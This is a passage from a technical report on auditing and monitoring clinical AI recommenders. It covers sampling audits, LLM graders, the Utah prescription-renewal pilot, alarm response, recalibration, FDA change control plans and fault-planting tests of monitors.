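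They then have to weight the results. Each case from the first group stands for 2 patients and each case from the second for 16, so the average results of 7.5 and 0.31 cases give the right total:

7.5 × 2 + 0.31 × 16 = 20

Without the weights, eight cases in 200 charts would suggest about 70 missed cases a month.

The main gain is in finding errors to learn from. The standard error of the estimated total falls only from about 13 cases to 9, because a single missed case in the second group adds 16 to the total. Leaving that group out would make the estimate look steadier, but the hospital would never see errors that lack a warning sign, such as a chemotherapy patient's death from sepsis that staff attribute to the cancer.

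### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Sampling becomes essential when software works without a human reader. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss software that would report an X-ray as normal and close the case. UK law currently forbids this because a human has to sign off each report, but one product, made by Oxipit, has European approval for it.

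Hospitals usually audit software that reads X-rays by comparing its answers with radiologists' reports. If no radiologist reads an X-ray, there is no report to compare. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report on a random selection of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. They doubt that a hospital could rely on staff to report mistakes as they are discovered, because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

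A random audit of the X-rays that the software calls normal would have to be large to detect a drop in sensitivity. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned to identify normal X-rays had a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity between 28% and 67%. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. It calls 3,530 X-rays normal, of which 30 are abnormal. An audit of 300 of these X-rays will find two or three errors on average. If sensitivity drops to 98%, the number of errors doubles to 60, but the audit will still find only about five on average. An alarm set at six errors, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%, would detect the doubling about four times in ten.

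The auditors would also have to agree on what counts as normal. Nash and colleagues point out that no standard definition exists, and that a normal X-ray for a young, healthy person may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. A strict auditor could record an old, harmless scar as a missed abnormality.

They also suggest giving radiologists a random share of normal X-rays to keep their skills up. Radiologists who see only abnormal images may gradually lose their sense of what normal looks like, which would also make them worse auditors.

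The Royal College of Radiologists recommends regular audits of software that works alongside radiologists. Ideally, an audit compares the software's results with pathology results or the patient's final outcome. If neither is available, it uses a radiologist's report or a follow-up scan. In the College's example, the software looks for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The department searches its written reports for the condition, matches them with the AI's results, and asks an expert to settle any disagreements.

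This method saves time because the AI and the radiologist agree on most results, but it can't find errors they share. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax. The radiologists report 90 of them, and the AI flags 80 of those 90 and 4 of the other 10. The audit counts the six patients whom both missed as correct negative results, so it confirms only 94 cases and gives the AI a sensitivity of 89% (84 of 94) instead of the true 84%.

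The department can compare the AI's answers with radiologists' reports most reliably during silent running, because radiologists who see the answers may let them influence their reports.

In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement about pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, which could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring. The College lets each department choose the sample size. With 100 X-rays in each audit, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight, compared with about one time in 500 with 400 X-rays in each.

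The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that makes this kind of comparison across many sites. It collects the AI's results with information from the radiologists' reports and details of the scan, so a department can compare its figures with those of others. An unusual disagreement rate at one site might be due to its scanners or its patients. The registry can't detect errors that the AI and the radiologist share, however, because it still uses the radiologist's report as the standard.

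### Blinding and disagreement between reviewers

Expert reviewers can defer to the AI as easily as users do. The hospital should therefore mix charts of flagged and unflagged patients and remove the scores and alerts before the experts see them. If the experts are judging whether the advice was reasonable when it was given, the hospital should also hide what happened later, since a reviewer who knows the patient died will find warning signs more easily. Perfect blinding is difficult because a nurse's note may mention the alert.

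When the recommender's errors are rare, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose one doctor reads all 1,800 charts of unflagged patients, finds the 20 missed cases, and wrongly diagnoses sepsis in 2% of the other 1,780. The doctor will report about 56 missed cases, and the recommender's sensitivity will appear to be 59% instead of 80%. A second doctor should independently check every chart the first marks as a missed case, with a third to settle disagreements.

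A high rate of agreement between reviewers can also mislead. Suppose two doctors each diagnose sepsis in 10 of 100 charts and agree about 90 of the charts. If they had picked their 10 charts at random, they would still have agreed about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

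A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two doctors are much less consistent than one would expect from the 90% figure. The hospital should ask them to discuss the disputed charts and tighten the definition of sepsis before it uses their verdicts to judge software.

### Prescription renewals in Utah and advice in Kenya

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The state is using physician review to decide when the system can operate without that review. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The AI either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a physician.

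Under the plan Healthesystems describes, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review the renewals afterwards, so a mistaken renewal could reach a patient before anyone noticed it. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter first stage, in which physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The difference is important because 250 patients renewing one drug each would average only 1.3 patients per drug across 192 drugs.

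In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them.

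Most of those disagreements may have been minor. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to slides from the State of Utah, the system generally erred on the side of caution, and reviewers agreed with it as often as with each other.

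This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were not blind to the AI's recommendations. Physicians can also agree and be wrong. If the patient's record lacks a recent kidney test, two physicians and the AI may all approve a drug that the test would have ruled out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record, and the state's slides list better access to records among the changes to the programme.

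The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This addresses the concern about immediate harm, but it doesn't show when the reviews can safely stop. Even if physicians found no serious error among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. The state has since started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list.

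*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 visits to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a language-model tool that warned them of possible mistakes, and others did not. Independent physicians rated a sample of visits from both groups. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

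Utah's figures can't show whether the AI's renewals are better or worse than ordinary ones, because they include no comparison group. In the Kenyan study, reviewers worked from clinicians' notes, and the tool also commented on those notes, so fuller notes could make the same care look better. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also took part in the study.

### Language models as graders

Expert review is slow, so developers increasingly use language models for grading. A model could read all 2,000 of the hospital's charts overnight. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used one to check medical answers against criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer tells someone to seek emergency care. In most of the areas tested, the model matched physicians' verdicts at least as well as the average physician did. But checking an answer against a specific written criterion is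 easier, and leaves less room for error, than deciding from a whole chart whether a patient had sepsis at 9:00.

An automated grader can help choose which charts doctors review even if its verdicts are unreliable. Suppose it correctly marks 18 of the 20 missed sepsis cases but also wrongly marks 5% of the other 1,780 unflagged patients. Its total of 107 is more than five times the true number of missed cases. But doctors who read those 107 charts will find 18 missed cases, or about one in six, compared with one in 90 if they read charts at random.

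Using the grader's scores to measure quality is riskier. Suppose the hospital has another recommender, built on a language model, that makes 2,000 prescribing recommendations a month. The grader accepts 95% of them. Doctors then assess a random 200 without seeing the grader's verdicts.

| | Doctors accept | Doctors reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 178 | 14 |
| Grader rejects | 2 | 6 |

The grader and the doctors agreed on 184 of the 200 pieces of advice, or 92%, but the grader caught only 6 of the 20 that the doctors rejected. A developer who reported only the 92% would hide the grader's main weakness.

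One likely cause is that the grader shares the recommender's mistakes. If both run on the same model and it has learned an outdated dose, the grader will approve that dose. Buying the grader from another supplier may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The grader may also repeat the recommender's errors if both read the same faulty patient record.

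The hospital can use the doctors' sample to correct the grader's average. Statisticians call one version of this method prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = grader's share of all cases + (doctors' share − grader's share) in the sample

In the sample, the doctors accepted 90% and the grader 96%, so the corrected share is 95% + (90% − 96%) = 89%. The correction works even if the grader is biased, as long as the sample is random and the doctors are right.

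In this example, however, the grader barely improves the estimate. The doctors' sample alone gives 90% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and adding the grader reduces the standard error only to about 2.0. If the grader had disagreed with the doctors about 4 cases instead of 16, the standard error would have dropped to about 1 point, as if the doctors had reviewed several times as many cases. The hospital should therefore check how often a grader agrees with its own doctors before paying for it to read every case.

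The hospital also has to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes either model, because the old correction may no longer apply. Rare, dangerous errors need a separate test. If one piece of advice in 1,000 is a potentially fatal overdose, a random sample of 200 will contain no such case about four times in five, and the corrected average will not show that the grader is approving them. The hospital can check by giving the grader past cases with known overdoses and counting how many it rejects.

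## Responding to an alarm and updating the safety case

Suppose the cumulative sum that tracks the invented hospital's missed cases raises an alarm. Of the last 50 patients with confirmed sepsis, the recommender flagged 31 within two hours, a sensitivity of 62%. Its usual sensitivity is 76%, and the safety case requires at least 75%.

### From alarm to restored service

An analyst first checks whether the alarm is real. A duplicated record or a new definition of sepsis could have triggered it, so the analyst recalculates sensitivity with last month's method and reruns the model on the fixed reference dataset. This check needs a deadline because patients remain at risk in the meantime. If nobody has explained the alarm by the next morning, the hospital should treat it as real.

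A senior clinician then estimates the danger. At a sensitivity of 62%, about 25 of every 100 septic patients get antibiotics late, up from about 20, according to the formula the hospital used to set its limit. That is five or six more patients a month, so the hospital has a day or so to decide what to do. If a recommender is suggesting tenfold overdoses, the hospital should switch it off within minutes and investigate afterwards.

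Switching off the sepsis recommender could delay treatment for more patients. Before the launch, when nurses screened every patient by hand, 25 of every 100 septic patients got antibiotics late. If nurses have since stopped screening and would notice only half of the septic patients without alerts, 50 of every 100 would get antibiotics late. For now, the hospital would do better to leave the alerts on, resume manual screening, and tell staff not to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

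Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, who urged hospitals to settle who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it. The article distinguishes the power to override the tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to declare it safe to use again. Stopping should be easier than restarting. A nurse who sees a dangerous recommendation can't wait for a committee, but a manager who misses the alerts shouldn't be able to bring them back alone. One workable division of authority is:

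| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | The monitoring analyst, by a deadline |
| Judge the danger | The senior clinician responsible for the recommender |
| Restrict or suspend use | Any user for one patient; a senior clinician on duty, at any hour, for a ward or the whole hospital |
| Find the cause | Engineers and clinicians together, with access to the developer's logs |
| Choose a remedy | The recommender's clinical and technical owners, with the developer if the model has to change |
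| Test the remedy | Someone who did not build it |
| Restore service | The clinical and technical owners, who must both agree |

Yousef and colleagues similarly recommend that pathology laboratories set thresholds in advance for issuing a warning and for stopping a tool, and temporarily suspend it if it threatens safety. After a significant change to the scanner, software or workflow, laboratories would revalidate the tool before switching it back on.

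If the hospital suspends the recommender, the screen has to show this, or staff may take the lack of alerts as reassurance. The hospital also needs enough staff to screen patients by hand and written instructions for them, since nurses hired after the launch may never have done it. Al-Horani and Tadesse suggest stress tests that simulate a sudden loss of performance or a failed data feed. Such a test could include an hour in which a ward works without alerts. The recommender can keep scoring patients silently during a suspension, which gives engineers fresh data for testing a repair.

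### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

In this example, the log shows that the lactate field has been blank for nearly every patient for three weeks. The laboratory had renamed the test, and the software was filling each blank with a normal value. To check whether this explains the fall, engineers put the real lactate results into the records of the 19 patients the recommender missed and run the model again. It now flags seven of them, bringing the total to 38 of 50, or 76%.

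| Remedy | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Inputs are missing, late or wrong | The fault returns because nobody monitors the feed |
| Move the alert threshold | The model still ranks patients well, but flags too many or too few | More false alerts, or more missed cases |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks patients well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | The number of alerts changes unexpectedly |
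| Retrain | The relation between the measurements and the illness has changed | New errors, or lessons learned from bad records |
| Return to an earlier version | An update caused the fault | The old version may not suit current patients or data |
| Withdraw the recommender | Nothing else brings it within its limits | Staff lose its correct alerts too |

The hospital should repair the feed. Lowering the threshold might bring sensitivity back above 75%, but it would also cause more false alerts, and the threshold would be too low once the lactate results returned. Going back to an earlier version of the model would not help, because it would receive the same blank field. Retraining on data from the past three weeks would be worse, because the new model would learn to ignore lactate and would keep doing so after the repair.

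Rolling back to an earlier version is the quickest remedy for a bad update if the hospital has kept everything the old version needs, including its alert threshold. The threshold must match the version because the same score can mean something different in each one. The old version may also need inputs in a format that the hospital no longer uses. If the recommender relies on a supplier's language model, the supplier may have shut the old model down. The hospital can check for these problems by practising a rollback before it needs one.

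Before restoring normal service, the hospital can replay several months of past cases through the repaired system in an afternoon. If the fault was in a data feed, the replay and a few days of live checks may be enough. A retrained model needs a longer silent run, because replaying past cases doesn't test how it handles new ones. The hospital should also review the patients treated during the fault and tell the doctors of those affected. At five or six extra late treatments a month, about four patients were affected in three weeks.

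### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without changing the model itself. The usual method, logistic recalibration, fits two numbers, a and b, to recent patients whose outcomes the hospital knows:

logit(new probability) = a + b × logit(old probability)

where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The number a moves every probability up or down. The number b, the calibration slope, spreads the probabilities out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1. A well-calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1, so the formula leaves its probabilities unchanged.

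Software normally estimates a and b from hundreds of patients, but two groups are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose 10% of the patients to whom the recommender gave a probability of 20% had sepsis, as did 50% of those to whom it gave 80%. The logits of the old probabilities are −1.39 and 1.39, and those of the observed rates are −2.20 and 0. Therefore:

b = (0 + 2.20) ÷ (1.39 + 1.39) = 0.79

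a = 0 − 0.79 × 1.39 = −1.10

For a new patient with an old probability of 60%, whose logit is 0.41, the formula gives −1.10 + 0.79 × 0.41 = −0.78. This corresponds to a probability of 31%.

Recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk as long as b is positive, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged and can't fix poor ranking. It can still change who gets an alert. If the hospital sends alerts at 30% or above, a patient now needs an old probability of about 58% to get one. Both the number of alerts and the sensitivity will fall unless the hospital also lowers the threshold.

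Like retraining, recalibration can mislead if the alerts have already altered the outcomes it uses.

### When a better model breaks trusted cases

An update can raise average accuracy and still harm patients. Suppose that, of 100 septic patients, the old model flags 80 and a retrained model flags 85. The new model catches 13 of the 20 patients the old one missed, but misses 8 the old one caught. Those 8 are older patients with pneumonia, whom nurses had stopped checking closely because the old model almost never missed them.

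As before, assume that staff treat 90% of flagged patients in time.

| | Old model | New model, staff notice half of the 8 | New model, staff notice none of the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients treated late | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Other patients treated late | 10 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 20 |

A developer who assumed that staff would notice half of the patients the model misses would expect the update to help two people a month. But if nurses rely on what they learned about the old model, the update harms two people a month.

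The developer has to run the old and new versions of the model on the same past patients and list every case that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. Comparing the two versions' overall sensitivities would not reveal these cases, because newly detected cases can offset newly missed ones. Clinicians can then look for a pattern in the list. If they find one, the developer can fix the problem before release, or the hospital can tell nurses to screen the affected group of patients by hand. This test also detects catastrophic forgetting of rare cases, in which retraining makes the model worse at recognizing them.

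### Should an alarm trigger retraining?

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose numerical triggers in a framework called STRAICS (Socio-Technical Resilience Assurance for Intelligent Clinical Systems).

| Measure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index, which compares old and new data | Above 0.1 | Investigate |
| Population stability index | Above 0.2 | Retrain |
| AUROC | Falls by more than 5% | Review |
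| Calibration slope | Off by more than 20% | Review |
| Brier score | Rises by more than 15% | Review |

The recalibration example, with a slope of 0.79, would narrowly qualify for a review. The framework also grades alarms as yellow (investigate), orange (recalibrate) or red (roll back).

Nobody has shown that these limits work. Al-Horani and Tadesse present no trial of them and call for studies to validate the framework. They also say that each institution must adjust the limits to its own patients and tolerance for risk. Several of the limits would suit the invented hospital poorly. When its monthly alerts rose from 200 to 300, the stability index was only 0.026. Calculated on two bands, alert and no alert, the index would reach 0.2 only at about 535 alerts a month.

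Other limits would be too easy to cross. If influenza raised the number of flagged patients from 200 to 260 and every probability were still correct, the Brier score would rise by about 20%, because more patients would have uncertain outcomes. With only 25 septic patients a week, the weekly AUROC of a model whose true AUROC is 0.85 would fall more than 5% below that value by chance alone about one week in five. Al-Horani and Tadesse say that a weighted combination of the measures prevents false alarms, but they don't give the weights.

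The framework is also unclear about what should happen automatically. According to the text, an index above 0.2 triggers retraining. But in the table, human review and root-cause analysis come before any decision, and retraining isn't among the decisions listed. The colours also specify a remedy before anyone knows the cause. For example, a red alarm over the missing lactate results would prompt a rollback, which would not help.

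Yousef and colleagues take a firmer position, that retraining is one option after an investigation has found the root cause and never an automatic response to a shift in the data. The lactate example supports them, although their framework has not been formally validated either.

Routine retraining does not have to wait for an investigation, and it improved the simulated hospital-admission model, although that model's predictions could not affect its later training data. A hospital could get much of that speed at less risk by letting software train a candidate model automatically and requiring people to find the cause of the alarm, compare the candidate with the current model and approve its release.

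### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A hospital often can't change the model, because the recommender is a medical device that a regulator authorised in a particular form. In the United States, significant changes to such a device normally require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the developer get approval for specified changes before making them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says these plans are meant to support repeated improvement without a new submission for each change.

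The plan is optional. In a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained its three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each change the developer intends to make, and whether it will happen automatically and at every site.
- The modification protocol sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
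- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, against the device without any changes.

Comparing each version with the original prevents a gradual decline. If a developer only had to show that each update was no more than one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by ten points over ten updates.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting the same kind of input from a new source, and improving performance for a subgroup. The device must keep its intended use. Automatic updates are possible in principle, but the FDA suggests setting firm boundaries for them and discussing them with the agency early. The guidance covers generative AI but has no recommendations specific to it.

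One example in the webinar was an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. If a retrained version is 20% faster and equally accurate, the developer can release it without a new submission to the FDA. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug would need a new submission, because the plan doesn't mention that change. A listed change also falls outside the plan if the developer departs from the protocol or the new version misses a pass mark. The developer must then follow the ordinary rules for changes, which FDA officials expect to require a new submission in most of these cases.

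One developer has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients it had not been trained on. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in each subgroup. That requirement would catch a large drop in performance among older patients with pneumonia if they were one of the subgroups, but a new version could still pass while making new errors in a subgroup if it corrected as many old ones there.

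Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of those 28 were radiology devices. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. The count doesn't show how many developers have used their plans.

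A plan is poorly suited to cases where a supplier replaces the language model inside a recommender. The FDA's webinar did not discuss this case, but the general rule suggests that the plan would have to describe the replacement and the developer would have to test the new model before release. The developer can do both if the supplier offers fixed versions and gives notice. If the supplier changes the model without warning, patients receive its advice before the developer can test it, and a plan cannot provide advance approval for that.

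Hospitals can use a device's labelling to find out what to expect. The FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device has a plan for changes, describe the changes made so far and explain how users will hear about new ones.

### Changing the safety case

The lactate fault contradicted the claim in the hospital's safety case that the recommender catches at least 75% of septic patients in time. The hospital should mark this claim as unsupported on the day it confirms the alarm, then trace which other claims depend on it, such as the claim that no more than 20 of every 100 septic patients get antibiotics late. Until the repair, the hospital has to replace the unsupported claim with a temporary argument. For example, it could argue that nurses are screening every patient by hand, with ward records as evidence.

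Repairing the feed brings sensitivity back to 76%, but the old argument is still incomplete because it depended on somebody noticing if an important measurement stopped arriving, and for three weeks nobody did. The hospital needs to add this hazard to its list, along with a claim that software will detect a blank lactate field within, say, an hour. Engineers can test the claim by cutting the feed and timing the alarm.

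Routine monitoring results should change the safety case too, because they can show that a claim holds for most patients but not all. The recommender flags only 20% of septic chemotherapy patients in time, compared with 82% of other septic patients. The hospital could limit its claim to patients not on chemotherapy and argue separately that screening by nurses protects chemotherapy patients.

Separate figures also allow a forecast. If a new cancer ward doubles the share of septic patients on chemotherapy to 20%, overall sensitivity will be about:

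0.80 × 82% + 0.20 × 20% = 70%

The hospital can see before the ward opens that the recommender will fall below 75%, although the model will not have changed.

### Estimating failure rates by situation

*CUBICS*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, turns this idea into a method for updating a safety case with data from use. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as every combination of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. For each situation they count successes, r, and failures, f, and calculate:

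estimated success rate = (r + 2a) ÷ (r + f + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + f + 2)

Here, a is the success rate that engineers assume before they have any data, usually 0.5. With no data, the estimate equals a and the uncertainty is 1. As cases accumulate, the data outweigh the assumption and the uncertainty approaches 0.

Sometimes it is uncertain which situation the system is in. If the system fails when there is an 80% chance that it is raining and a 20% chance that it is dry, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. It then calculates an overall success rate by weighting each situation's success rate by how often that situation occurs, and propagates the uncertainty to the result.

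The researchers first simulated 5,000 uses of a detector in eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen. The estimates approached the true rates but stayed less certain in rare situations. However, the simulation always identified the situation correctly, so it did not test how cases are split between situations.

They then trained a detector on a public collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in 10,000 other images it found.

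| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog. Combining the results for each situation with the CUBICS method gives the same 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because the method accounts for how little data some situations have. An engineer could respond by collecting more images in fog or by preventing the car from relying on the detector in fog.

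The foggy result is based on only 22 people, who may have appeared in just a few images. Changing the initial assumption from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate from 21.7% to 28.3%, while the clear-daytime estimate barely changes. The detector missed the only truck in the foggy-night data. From that one case, the method estimates a success rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas a simple percentage would be 0%.

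Putting cases in the wrong group is more dangerous than the paper suggests. The researchers deliberately moved clear-daytime cases into the foggy group and concluded that this mostly blurs the difference between situations without creating false confidence. But by their formula, moving 1% of the clear-daytime cases would raise the foggy estimate from 25% to about 51% and cut its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03. A hospital that recorded a few ordinary patients as chemotherapy patients could hide the recommender's weakness in the same way.

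The method also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays constant and that all failures matter equally, so missing a pedestrian directly ahead counts the same as missing one far away. The number of situations multiplies with every condition engineers add, so many will have almost no data. The method also leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list. The researchers used stored images, so they have not yet shown that the method works on a system in service.

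The assumption of a constant failure rate is the most serious problem for a hospital. Suppose the recommender has flagged 80% of 3,600 septic patients over three years, and then its true sensitivity drops to 60%. Because old cases count as much as new ones, the estimated sensitivity would take a year to fall below 75%. A cumulative sum chart would detect the drop within weeks. The hospital should therefore use control charts to detect a change, and start new counts for the safety case once it has confirmed one. It should also start new counts after each update to the model, since success with the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

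## Why monitoring is unfinished when safety is assessed

In 2022, Festor and colleagues assessed the safety of the AI Clinician, Imperial College London's system for suggesting doses of fluid and vasopressor. They used AMLAS, the six-stage method from the University of York, and produced a safer model. But they worked entirely on stored records and left field tests for later.

### Four dangerous choices

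Experts disagree about the best dose for a septic patient, so the researchers couldn't mark each recommendation as right or wrong. But some doses are plainly dangerous, and clinicians on the team defined four dangerous choices, covering too much and too little of each treatment. The researchers then counted how often doctors had made these choices at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records.

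| Dangerous choice | Decision points with a patient at risk | Clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, for a patient with low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, for a patient with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, for a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
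| The maximum fluid dose, for a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

These counts add up to 1,000 more than the researchers' total of 21,489, perhaps because some decisions fit two descriptions.

The original AI Clinician learned from a single reward, gaining points if a patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and losing points if the patient had died. The researchers then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous choice in the records. They found that figure by trial and error.

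| Who chose the dose | Dangerous choices | Share of decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model made 12% fewer dangerous choices than the clinicians, but the original model had already achieved more than half of that reduction. A penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it, so nearly 19,000 dangerous choices remained. A fixed limit on the output could have blocked all of them.

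The comparison may also be unfair to the clinicians. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some records probably came from dying patients whose low blood pressure staff had decided not to treat. Doctors also raise blood pressure on purpose after some kinds of bleeding in the brain. The researchers did not measure whether patients did worse after the dangerous choices, and no patient received a dose because the AI suggested it.

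Two of the researchers announced in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) that the next step was to test how doctors work with the AI in a simulated intensive-care unit. In the simulation that followed, doctors responded to suggestions the researchers had written themselves. The results therefore can't show how often the AI Clinician gives bad advice, or whether anyone would notice if its advice got worse over a year.

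### Data that do not exist before launch

The simplest explanation for unfinished monitoring is that a recommender produces no live data until it is in use. Festor and colleagues had good reason to wait, since they thought field tests were best done after more work on stored records. No hospital should try a prototype on patients just to complete a safety case. Before launch, the invented hospital can't know how quickly its nurses will respond to alerts or how many cases of organ failure prompt treatment will prevent.

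This explains why a safety case lacks results from live use, but not why the monitor itself is missing, since developers can build one and test it on stored records.

A developer can't set one limit on the number of alerts for every customer, because Michigan and Emory needed very different alert thresholds for the same model. But a hospital can set provisional limits by running the recommender on last year's patients, then correct them after a silent run.

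Neither explanation accounts for hospitals that have used a recommender for years and still don't monitor it, because these hospitals have both live data and a local history.

### Planned, built, tested and running

A developer who writes that a recommender "is monitored" could mean any of four things. The example below is the check for blank lactate results that the fictional hospital added to its safety case.

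| State of the monitor | What an assessor can examine | In the lactate example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A document | A paragraph promises that software will look for blank results |
| Built | Working software | The check can read the hospital's records and send an alarm |
| Tested | Results of trials with known faults | Engineers cut the feed 20 times and timed each alarm |
| Running | Alarms and responses from live use | The check runs every hour, and a named person answers its alarms |

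The missing lactate results went unnoticed for three weeks, and a monitoring plan alone would not have shortened that time. Untested monitoring software might not have helped either. For example, it might have checked for an empty field after the recommender had already filled it with a normal value.

Before launch, an assessor can reasonably ask the developer and hospital to have built and tested a monitor. They can't have a record of it in live use until after launch, so the assessor could approve the recommender for one or two wards and make wider use depend on the alarms and responses recorded in the first months.

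### Replaying past records and planting faults

The invented hospital can test its monitor by replaying last year's records. Each blood result has to appear at the time it originally reached the record, and each diagnosis on the day someone confirmed it. If the software received everything at once, the monitor would seem faster than it is.

A replay helps estimate how often the monitor gives false alarms, but one year without any is weak evidence that they are rare. If the monitor averages one false alarm every six years, it has about an 85% chance of raising none in a year. If it averages one every eight months, it still has a 22% chance of raising none.

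The hospital can learn more by running the monitor on data from periods when it knows something changed, such as the spring of 2020 or the month when a laboratory replaced its analyser. This shows whether the monitor would have raised an alarm, and how quickly. Few hospitals will have many such periods on record, so engineers can also plant faults in a copy of the data.

| Planted fault | What it tests |
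|---|---|
| Lactate results go blank from a random date | The check for missing data |
| One ward's temperatures switch to Fahrenheit | Whether the monitor notices a fault in a single ward |
| An update arrives with the old alert threshold | The version log and the count of alerts |
| One in eight timely alerts disappears at random | The cumulative sum of missed cases |
| Alerts disappear for all chemotherapy patients | The charts for small groups |

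The last fault would lower overall sensitivity only from 76% to 74%, so a monitor tracking only that figure would probably miss it for months.

Someone who did not build the monitor should choose which faults to plant and when, and keep this secret from the people who will answer the alarms. The test should include faults on a Sunday night as well as on a weekday morning, because an alarm is useless if nobody responds. A silent run is a good time to do this, because a planted fault can't affect a patient.

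Even if the monitor detects all 20 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind could be as low as 86%. Detecting 60 out of 60 would raise that lower bound to 95%. The test also covers only faults that somebody thought of.

Researchers already use this method on drift detectors, for example by adding side-view X-rays to a stream of front views. A hospital would have to extend it to the whole chain, from the data feed to the clinician who decides whether to suspend the recommender.

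### How many US hospitals monitor their models

The best figures on how much hospitals monitor predictive AI come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers for the US health department. Predictive AI here means any model that produces a risk score or a classification inside the electronic health record, from sepsis alerts to forecasts of missed appointments.

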